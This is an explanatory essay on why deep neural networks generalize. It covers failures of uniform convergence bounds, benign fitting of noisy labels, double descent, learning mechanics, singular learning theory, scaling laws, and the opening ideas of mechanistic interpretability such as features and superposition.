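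The bounds have $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator, where $m$ is the number of training examples, but the numerator contains measurements of the weights that also grow with $m$. The weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit, and the product of the factors by which each layer can stretch its input grew in proportion to $m$. The effect was worst when training used one example at a time and milder with larger batches. VC bounds at least shrink with more data, so in this respect the refined bounds were worse.

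### A case where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed the method behind all these bounds, which theorists call uniform convergence. A class $\mathcal{H}$ has this property, up to a gap $\epsilon$, if

$$\Pr_S\left[\ \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left|R(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)\right| \le \epsilon\ \right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $S$ is the training sample and $\hat{R}_S(h)$ is the error of $h$ on it. In words, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples, every function in the class has a training error within $\epsilon$ of its true error. The union bound and VC dimension both lead to statements of this kind.

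A theorist can make $\epsilon$ smaller by excluding from the class functions that a network could compute but that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter excluded all such functions and still found a case in which $\epsilon$ is close to 1.

Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals $2y\mathbf{u}$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The noise part $\mathbf{z}$ has $D$ coordinates, far more than there are examples. Each is an independent draw from a bell curve around zero with variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $\mathbf{z}$ is about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example, which produces

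$$\mathbf{w}_1 = 2m\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \sum_i y_i \mathbf{z}_i$$

The signal weights $\mathbf{w}_1$ point in the right direction. The noise weights $\mathbf{w}_2$ are the sum, over all training examples, of the noise multiplied by the label. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by its weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum.

On a new input, the signal part contributes $2m\mathbf{u} \cdot 2y\mathbf{u} = 4y$. The new noise is unrelated to the old noise, so its contribution nearly cancels out, with a typical size of $32\sqrt{m/D}$, which is 0.32 for 100 examples and a million noise coordinates. The total is therefore close to $4y$ and almost always has the right sign.

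On a training input, $\mathbf{w}_2$ contains that input's own noise, which adds about $32y$ for a total of $36y$. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, changes the total to $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

The altered sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the bell curve is symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence allows a theorist to discard an unlucky fraction of samples, at most a quarter in this theorem. The remaining samples have a total probability of at least three quarters, and so do their altered versions, so the two collections must overlap. This means that at least one sample remains along with its altered version. The classifier trained on that sample has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on the altered version, so $\epsilon$ must be nearly 1. The best possible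 guarantee is therefore almost worthless, even though every classifier in the class has a low true error.

Uniform convergence fails because it must also cover the case where a classifier is tested on the altered version of its own training sample, which never happens in practice.

The argument also applies to bounds that give each function its own gap, and Nagarajan and Kolter extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds. The Occam bound does badly here because $\mathbf{w}_2$ records the noise of the whole sample and takes many bits to write down. Setting $\mathbf{w}_2$ to zero gives a classifier with a short description, a good guarantee and nearly the same answers on new inputs, but the guarantee covers this new classifier, not the original. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the successful bounds for compressed networks also work by removing the part that stores noise.

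Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this into a method. They choose a simpler stand-in $g$ for the learned function $h$ and split the gap into three parts:

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) = [R(h) - R(g)] + [R(g) - \hat{R}(g)] + [\hat{R}(g) - \hat{R}(h)]$$

Uniform convergence bounds the middle part. In the linear example, $g$ could be the classifier without $\mathbf{w}_2$. The last part is zero because both classifiers fit the training sample, and the first is tiny because new noise hardly affects the answer. But the first part always needs its own argument. Negrea and colleagues supply one for linear regression and for a constructed example similar to Nagarajan and Kolter's, but the question remains open for deep networks.

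### The two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same failure in a real network. They used points in 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell the classes apart on $m$ points, with $m$ between about 4,000 and 65,000. Its test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$.

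Moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and changing its label to match produces a mirrored copy of the sample. The network misclassified every point in this copy, even when there were 60,000 of them. The copy is again as probable as the original, so uniform convergence fails for the same reason.

Plots of the network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, show that around random new points it usually runs between the spheres, as it should. Around a training point, it bulges far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. Because the bulges are tiny in a space of 1,000 dimensions, new points almost never land in one. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn functions that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training examples.

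That remains a conjecture. The theorem covers only two-sided guarantees, which cap the difference between true and training error in both directions, and it does not apply to training with an explicit penalty such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits the pair with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set of functions must be vacuous in deep learning, but they proved this only for their own examples.

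*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) gives a broader impossibility result. If a model is large enough to fit any labels, no bound computed only from the training sample and the learned function can be close to the true error for every training method and every source of data. A bound could still be close for the sources people care about, such as photographs, but then the explanation has to include some fact about those sources.

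### Fitting noise without much harm

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every training label, right or wrong, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network could therefore memorise thousands of wrong labels and still classify most new pictures correctly, although textbooks had warned against fitting the training examples this closely.

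*Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of such effects, uses a calculation to show how hard they are to explain with a bound. It concerns kernel machines, an older method that classifies a new input by its similarity to each training example. Suppose there are two classes, and 80% of the labels in both the training and test sets are replaced by coin tosses. Half of the replaced labels are wrong, so even a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the test labels. Kernel machines that fit their noisy training labels exactly come close to this limit. Their training error is zero, so the gap between training and test error is at least 40 points. A bound on that gap is useful only if it stays below 50 points, because guessing has an error rate of 50%. The bound would therefore have to be accurate to within a factor of 1.25. According to the survey, no known general bound is that precise.

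The Occam bound doesn't usefully do it. Storing which labels are wrong takes about 0.97 bits per example, so the formula given earlier allows a gap of at least 58 points. The sharpest version for functions with no training errors gives a bound of 49% at best. These bounds correctly get worse as the noise increases, but they don't explain why memorising so many wrong labels does so little damage.

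Geometry gives part of an answer. If a triangle has a training example at each corner, two with the correct label $+1$ and one with the wrong label $-1$, a function that changes evenly from corner to corner fits all three. It gives wrong answers only in a smaller triangle around the bad corner, which covers a quarter of the total area. In $d$ dimensions the share is $1/2^d$, which is less than a thousandth for ten dimensions. The review *Deep learning* (2021) conjectures that something similar happens in neural networks, with a simple component making the useful predictions and a complicated one fitting the leftover noise without affecting predictions on most new inputs. This is close to Nagarajan and Kolter's picture of bulges.

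Wilson points out that the effect isn't special to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a method that assigns probabilities directly to functions and favours smooth ones, also fits CIFAR-10 with altered labels perfectly, and its accuracy also declines gradually as more labels change. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) reports the same for kernel machines on eight datasets but draws the opposite conclusion. It calls for new theory for kernel machines too, because none of the available bounds worked for them. Finding the effect in a simpler model makes it easier to study, but explains it only if someone has explained the simpler model.

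*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) examines the common advice to stop training before a model fits the noise. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, shallow models got worse late in training, but large, deep convolutional networks hardly did, even after they had learned all the random labels. For a kernel method on artificial data, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated exactly when the late decline disappears, which depends on the balance between the part of the kernel that learns the real rule and the parts that fit noise. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the deep networks.

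### Double descent

Traditional advice was to choose a medium-sized model. A small model misses real patterns, and a large one fits accidents of the sample, so a graph of test error against model size should be U-shaped. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error can rise to a sharp peak and then fall again as models grow, often to a lower level than before. They called this curve double descent. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just big enough to fit every training example.

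In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. Its first layer was random and fixed, so training set only the weights of the last layer. With 10,000 units in the first layer, one per example, the network's answers on new digits were useless. With many more units, it did better than the best of the smaller networks.

At the threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits all the examples, so training has to produce that one, even if the function swings wildly between the examples. Past the threshold, infinitely many settings fit, and the team's method picked the one with the smallest weights. To illustrate this, the team fitted curves to ten points. The overall size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 random units to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

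Belkin and colleagues found a similar peak in random forests, which average many decision trees. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes the effect in ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels. Test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, and also as training continues. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that adding examples while keeping a linear model's size fixed at some point brings the model to its threshold and makes its predictions worse.

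Wilson considers none of this mysterious. Physicists described double descent at least as early as 1989, and simple linear models reproduce it. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it doesn't contradict the older theory either. That theory splits the expected error into bias, which is how far off the average prediction is, and variance, which is how much predictions change from one training sample to another. Variance rises sharply near the threshold and can fall again past it. Many people assumed the theory implied that variance must keep growing with the number of weights, but it never did.

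The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that theorists understood about 95% of double descent by then, but describe harmless fitting of noise as a different and much more open problem. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous results for linear and kernel models, but no full theory for models beyond them, such as deep networks.

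Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that double descent matters much in practice. It usually disappears with ordinary precautions such as weight decay or early stopping, and studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) finds that wrong labels strengthen the peak in test error and that not all deep networks have one. Jeffares and van der Schaar have similar doubts about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Researchers have rarely seen grokking outside small artificial tasks without deliberately inducing it.

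Jeffares and van der Schaar make a good case against treating double descent as a central mystery. Their argument is weaker against the random-label experiment. Nobody trains on random labels in practice, but Zhang and colleagues used them to test general theories, which is how Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using odd effects.

### Fragile measures

Even if no bound is tight, researchers can hope that some measurement of the trained network rises and falls with its test error. Early results were discouraging. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a large comparison by Yiding Jiang and colleagues in which many of the complexity measures that appear in bounds correlated with generalization in the wrong direction, with lower complexity accompanying worse generalization.

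In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025; a different Zhang) tested whether such measures stay similar under small changes to training that hardly affect the network's performance. One measure was the path norm, which multiplies the weights along every route from input to output and combines the results. They trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With one common version of gradient descent, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the number of examples grew. With another, Adam, it was around 0.1 and went both up and down. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, it started above 100,000 and then fell by a factor of 10,000. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

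The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example, slowly falling with the first method and rising with Adam. Part of the problem is that doubling all the weights in a layer changes a measure that depends on their size, even though some networks still compute the same function.

A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits and clothing as for CIFAR-10, where the network makes far more mistakes. Zhang and Louis also report that both components of the compression bound behind the 16.6% guarantee for CIFAR-10 fail their tests. This counts against Wilson's position but doesn't refute it. The guarantee is still true, but an upper limit on the error can be valid without tracking what causes the error.

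One bound that did well is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and it improves as that probability rises. It ranked the three datasets correctly, followed the test error as the sample grew, and got steadily worse as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. But it doesn't account for training, so it can't reflect anything that gradient descent adds. They compute it with a Gaussian process, which leaves out how networks develop internal features.

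### Pointwise bounds

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to bring those features into the bound. For each layer they look at the activity that the training examples produce and count how many independent directions it really uses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and under some simplifying conditions, their bound is

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l} (d_l + d_{l-1})\, r_{l-1}}$$

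Here $d_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, and $r_{l-1}$ is the effective number of directions in the activity that enters it. A layer with thousands of units adds little to the sum if its input varies in only a few directions. The Riemannian dimension is a more exact version of the sum. It is "pointwise" because each trained network has its own value.

Trained networks seem to compress their activity in this way. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits with layers of 4,096 units, the later layers used between 12 and 22 directions. Li and Xu compared networks of different sizes and found that the Riemannian dimension fell as the networks grew, while the VC dimension rose. For a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Riemannian dimension was 2.6 million, about a thousand times smaller than the VC dimension of 2.7 billion. For the narrowest digit network, it was only 14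 times smaller.

On CIFAR-10, the trend in Riemannian dimension matched the measured gap fairly well. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, the dimension fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, with one rise on the way, and the gap shrank from 7.5 to 5.8 points. On the digits, the dimension also fell, but the gap stayed around 2 points with no clear trend.

Li and Xu write that this kind of complexity "sharply" explains generalization, but the bounds it gives are still vacuous. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, so even with a constant of 1, the best of these values gives a gap of $\sqrt{2{,}600{,}000/50{,}000}$, or about 720%. The Riemannian dimension of the 110-layer ResNet even exceeds its number of weights, 1.7 million.

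Li and Xu also acknowledge a gap in the theory. Without further conditions, the theorem depends on how the network responds to the whole source of data, which nobody can observe. To compute the bound from the training sample alone, they have to assume that the sample reveals the directions that matter, and they leave open the question of when it does. Their experiments also used only one training method, gradient descent with momentum, so it is unclear whether the Riemannian dimension would still work under the changes that made the path norm rise and fall.

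## The view that the explanation lies in the training process

A generalization bound applies to a network after training, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent arrived at a simple function. Some theorists think this is what needs explaining, and they study how the weights change during training.

### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of this kind is emerging and propose calling it "learning mechanics". Mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, and in this analogy the weights are the objects and the gradients are the forces.

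Learning mechanics aims to predict what a typical training run will do, rather than guarantee a result in the worst case. A prediction is good if it comes close to measured results, even if someone could construct a case where it fails. Most of the predictions are about averages over many weights or examples, such as the test loss.

Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every step of training. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but physicists can still predict its pressure, and averages over a network may be predictable in the same way.

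Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become simple when their size goes to infinity. Several measured quantities, including the test loss, follow short formulas. Theorists have also worked out how some of the settings that engineers choose by hand, such as the learning rate, affect training. Finally, networks with different designs and training data often behave alike and develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause.

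### A network with two weights

The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network. Its units add up their weighted inputs but don't apply a nonlinear function to the total, so the network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. Its training is still complicated, because its output depends on products of weights from different layers.

The smallest deep linear network has one input $x$ and two weights, and its output is $a \cdot b \cdot x$. Suppose that $x^2$ averages 1 over the training examples, and let $s$ be the average of the input times the correct answer. This number measures the strength of the pattern that links inputs to answers. Apart from a constant that training cannot change, the average loss (half the squared error) is $\tfrac12 (s - ab)^2$, so the best the network can do is $ab = s$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights follow

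$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

where time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Now write $u$ for the product $ab$. By the product rule, $u$ changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$. Two weights that start out equal stay equal, so $a^2 + b^2$ is just $2u$, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow while $u$ is near zero, speeds up, and slows again as $u$ approaches $s$. Starting from $u_0$, the network has learned half the pattern at time $\ln(s/u_0 - 1)/(2s)$. If $u$ starts at 0.001, that takes about 3.5 time units for a pattern of strength 1 and about 23 for a pattern of strength 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, these times correspond to about 350 and 2,300 steps.

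The order comes from having two layers. A network with a single weight, starting from zero, learns half of any pattern in about 0.7 time units, however strong the pattern is.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the general case, with many inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in algebra, splits the correlations between inputs and answers into separate patterns, each with its own strength. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the network learns each pattern independently, according to its own equation. The training loss then stays nearly flat for long stretches and drops quickly whenever the network learns the next pattern.

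This order could help with new inputs if accidental patterns in a sample tend to be weaker than real ones. Suppose the pattern of strength 0.1 is accidental. After 10 time units, the network has learned the strong pattern almost completely and only about 7% of the weak one. If training continues, the network learns the accidental pattern too. The order can have a lasting effect when many functions fit the examples equally well, because training may then fit all the examples with a few strong patterns and stop. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training steps all strengthen this preference for a few strong patterns.

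Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but exact results are scarce. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a proof that certain nonlinear two-layer networks learn in stages when the answer depends on only a few of the inputs. The length of each stage depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once. Nobody has a comparable account for the networks people use in practice.

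### Infinitely wide networks

Another simplification keeps the nonlinear rule but assumes that the weights hardly move. The output then changes in proportion to the change in each weight:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\big(w_j - w_j^{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, and the slopes $\partial f/\partial w_j$ keep the values they had at the start. A training step on one example $x'$ changes the answer on another input $x$ in proportion to

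$$K(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j}$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are, using the network's initial weights. If the network's answers on two pictures depend on the weights in much the same way, training on one picture also changes the answer on the other.

Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the kernel stays constant throughout training when the layers are infinitely wide. Width has this effect because the wider a layer is, the less each weight has to move to change the output. For example, a layer might have 10,000 units, each with an activity of size 1. In the usual setup, the next step adds up their weighted activities and divides by 100, the square root of 10,000, to keep the total from growing with width. If each of the 10,000 weights moves by only 0.01 in the helpful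 direction, the output changes by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 / 100 = 1$, which is enough to change the answer completely.

An infinitely wide network of this kind is therefore a kernel machine, and theorists can solve the equations that describe its training. With squared loss, the errors on the training examples split into separate components, each shrinking as $e^{-\kappa t}$, where the rate $\kappa$ depends on the kernel and the inputs. After 5 time units, a component with $\kappa = 1$ has fallen to 0.7% of its original size, while one with $\kappa = 0.1$ is still at 61%. The architecture determines the kernel, and therefore which functions the network learns quickly.

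For such networks, theorists can also compute the average test error itself, rather than just an upper bound on it, from the architecture, the target function and the statistics of the inputs. Simon and colleagues show that these calculations agree closely with experiments.

This kind of network, however, learns no features. The activity of its hidden units barely changes during training, so they respond to almost the same things as when their weights were random. As a result, the theory often predicts that a network needs far more examples than it does. Suppose the correct answer depends on a single weighted sum of a thousand inputs. An ordinary network can align its first-layer weights with that sum and largely ignore everything else, but a fixed kernel cannot adapt. Theorists have proved that, for problems of this type, networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods.

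Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed the difference in a small experiment, which Simon and colleagues repeated. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew a lot and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy".

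Networks can learn features even at infinite width. If the layer of 10,000 units divides its total by 10,000 instead of 100, each weight has to move by about 1 to have the same effect, and training is no longer lazy. But theorists have no general way to solve the training of nonlinear networks that learn features, which are the networks that most need explaining.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. In the network $a \cdot b \cdot x$, the weights 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 6. The theory concerns how much of the space of possible settings each solution occupies.

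It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts by assigning a probability to every setting of the weights instead of settling on one. The learner then raises the probability of the settings that predicted the examples well. A solution starts with an advantage if many settings close to it also predict well.

To measure this room, let $K(w)$ be the distance between the function with weights $w$ and the true function, and consider the share of weight settings for which $K(w)$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this share falls roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient, and a smaller $\lambda$ means more room. When only the weights near one particular solution are considered, the exponent is called the local learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposes it as a measure of the complexity of a single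 trained network rather than of a whole class.

Levine illustrates the idea with $K = a^2b^2$, where both weights lie between −1 and 1. Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss of the two-weight network when there is no pattern to learn. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, about 5.6% of all settings are good enough, because $a$ can be almost anything if $b$ is close to zero, and vice versa. $K = a^2 + b^2$ has a single best point, and only 0.008% of settings are good enough with the same $\epsilon$. The learning coefficient is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second.

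After $n$ examples, the probability of the settings around a solution is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$. Watanabe's free-energy formula gives

$$F_n \approx n L_n + \lambda \ln n$$

plus smaller terms. $L_n$ is the solution's average loss on the examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answers. In models where each function has only one weight setting and the loss rises in every direction around the best one, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it is often much lower, so counting weights overstates the penalty for size.

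The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and room. Suppose that a rough solution has a loss 0.001 higher than an exact one, but a learning coefficient that is lower by 5. With 50,000 examples, the extra loss counts 50 against the rough solution and the extra room counts $5 \ln 50{,}000$, or about 54, for it, so the learner favours the rough solution by roughly 60 to 1. With 100,000 examples, the loss counts 100 and the room 58, so the learner strongly favours the exact solution. The switch happens over a fairly narrow range of sample sizes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a switch between solutions with different coefficients.

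Watanabe also proved that the Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples is about $\lambda/n$, so among solutions that fit the truth exactly, the learner comes to favour those that generalize best. But gradient descent is not Bayesian learning. According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), experiments support a link between a trained network's local learning coefficient and its performance on new inputs, but no theorem yet establishes it.

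*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) partly closes this gap by showing that gradient descent with added noise and a small learning rate drifts towards solutions with more room around them. But the result requires smooth functions, so it doesn't cover the common rule that turns negative totals into zero. The formula also becomes exact only as the sample size $n$ goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that its errors on finite data may be enormous, because networks have so many weights.

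### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse raised a different objection. Skalse accepts that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning closely enough, but denies that the theory explains generalization. The functions a Bayesian learner favors depend on its starting probabilities and on which function each weight setting computes. Watanabe's theorem applies to almost any choice of these, so it applies equally to learners that generalize badly.

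Skalse gives the example of a machine with 15 weights that learns polynomials, and argues that it would favour a complicated polynomial over a simple one. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, wasn't sure that this machine does, but agreed that there are machines that behave this way.

Suppose a machine has one weight, $w$, which lies between 0 and 1, and its output for input $x$ is $w^3 + (1 - w^3)x^2$. If the only training example has input 1 and answer 1, every value of $w$ fits it perfectly. At $w = 1$ the function is a flat line, and at $w = 0$ it is the parabola $x^2$. Values with $w^3$ below 0.001 give almost exactly the parabola, and they make up 10% of the range. Only 0.03% of the range comes equally close to the flat line. The parabola's share is therefore about 300 times as large, although most people would call the line simpler.

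Murfet replied that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights within a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Murfet also distinguished two questions that people often confuse. The first is how a model with far too many weights can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't answer this second question, but argued that it reduces the problem to explaining why networks trained on natural data have low learning coefficients.

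Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected low coefficients to go with simplicity in real networks. Skalse thinks so too. But this is an extra assumption about neural networks, and most of the explanation depends on it. Murfet came to think the theory was mainly valuable for understanding sudden changes during training. Levine reports that estimates of the local learning coefficient jump at particular moments as small networks train, apparently when new internal structure forms.

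### What the theory predicts for real networks

One of the clearest successes of learning mechanics concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. The one-weight network from the beginning, with input 2 and correct answer 6, has the loss $(6 - 2w)^2$, whose curvature is 8. Each step multiplies the distance between the weight and its best value, 3, by $1 - 8\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 the factor is 0.2, so the weight approaches 3. At 0.3 the factor is −1.4, so the weight overshoots 3 by more at each step. Training on any loss of this shape becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$.

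When engineers train real networks on all the examples at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. Theorists have explained why it stops rising. The overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. In 2025, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues turned this explanation into equations that closely track the training of realistic networks. Theorists cannot yet explain why the sharpness of nonlinear networks rises, or why flatter solutions sometimes do better on new inputs.

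Flatness is also only loosely related to generalization. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Johannsen (2026) compared training with small and large batches. Sharpness differed by a factor of 11.8, but generalization differed by only 1.61 percentage points.

The theory of infinitely wide networks that learn features has also had a practical success. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, so engineers have to search for it again when they build a larger model. The theory shows how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights so that the best setting stays nearly the same across widths, which Greg Yang and colleagues confirmed on language models. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger one. But the theory only covers the infinite limit and doesn't fully explain why the method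 works so well at ordinary widths.

### Scaling laws

The test loss of large networks falls smoothly as they get more data, weights or computation, following power laws known as scaling laws. With $P$ tokens of training text, for example, the loss is roughly $L_\infty + c\,P^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the part that no amount of text can remove. Engineers measure the exponent $\alpha$ on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

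They do mention one recent advance. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two properties of the text. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The second is how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls toward its minimum as the number of context tokens $n$ grows. The gap shrinks roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.

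In a sample of $P$ tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can therefore only detect real correlations at distances where $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that, which means up to about $n = P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the model quickly learns to use everything within this range. The range then determines the loss, and the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

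For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the team measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should then extend the usable range by a factor of 3.7 and remove about 35% of the reducible loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the measured learning curves within the margins of error over most of the range tested, without any adjustment to make them fit.

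This is a real but limited prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues could not count long contexts directly, so they estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of models they had already trained. The usable range in their experiments was only a few dozen tokens, whereas current models handle contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. The formula also covers only the effect of more data, not of more weights or computation.

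*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how the loss falls as a model gets wider and so has more weights. The derived curves closely match experiments on real text. However, the model predicts each token from the previous one alone and represents tokens by fixed random numbers, so it does not learn features.

### Physics, biology and a narrower goal

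Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The study of a model's abilities and personality would then be its psychology. They don't expect learning mechanics to explain what a network's internal activity means, and challenge readers to write down a formula that uses pixel values to distinguish dogs from cats. But they hope it can support mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, for example, and a theory of training might provide one, or explain how particular circuits form.

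*Quick Paper Review* objects that this is a much smaller goal than the paper's title suggests. It says that most work in the field explains results people already knew. It treats the method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones as the main exception, but says that engineers could have found it by experiment or from a toy model. Even if the programme succeeds, according to the review, "there is no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network".

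Simon and colleagues accept the narrower goal. They write that a theory should leave out detail for the sake of insight, and that a map at full resolution would be as large as the world. This is a good answer for generalization, because predicting an average error doesn't require knowing the steps inside a network. But even for generalization, the theory is far from complete. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense, and if so, which sense.

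## The view that the learned algorithm can be recovered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the steps inside a particular network, which learning mechanics leaves out. They study one trained network at a time, propose a procedure that its weights carry out, and alter the network to see whether its answers change as they predicted. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had fully worked out the algorithm of a small network that had learned to add. Others have since traced parts of the computation in large language models.

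### Features and circuits

A feature is the closest thing a network has to a named variable in an ordinary program. It is a pattern of internal activity that stands for some property of the input. In the simplest case, the pattern is the activity of one unit. As Barez and colleagues recount, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper layers to more complicated patterns. Others soon found single units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

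A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out one part of the computation. Suppose one unit responds to pointed ears and another to whiskers, and both have large positive weights into a third unit that responds to cat faces. Those weights then amount to one step of an algorithm, in which ears and whiskers together count as evidence of a cat. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that networks consist of features like these, connected by algorithms that people can understand.

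### Superposition

Many units are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units. Each feature is represented by a direction in the space of possible activity instead of by its own unit, and the directions overlap. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic built small networks to study this effect in detail.

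A layer with two units can hold three features in this way. Its activity is a point in a plane, and the three features' directions can be 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The rule that turns negative totals into zero removes the two false readings. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer detects the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

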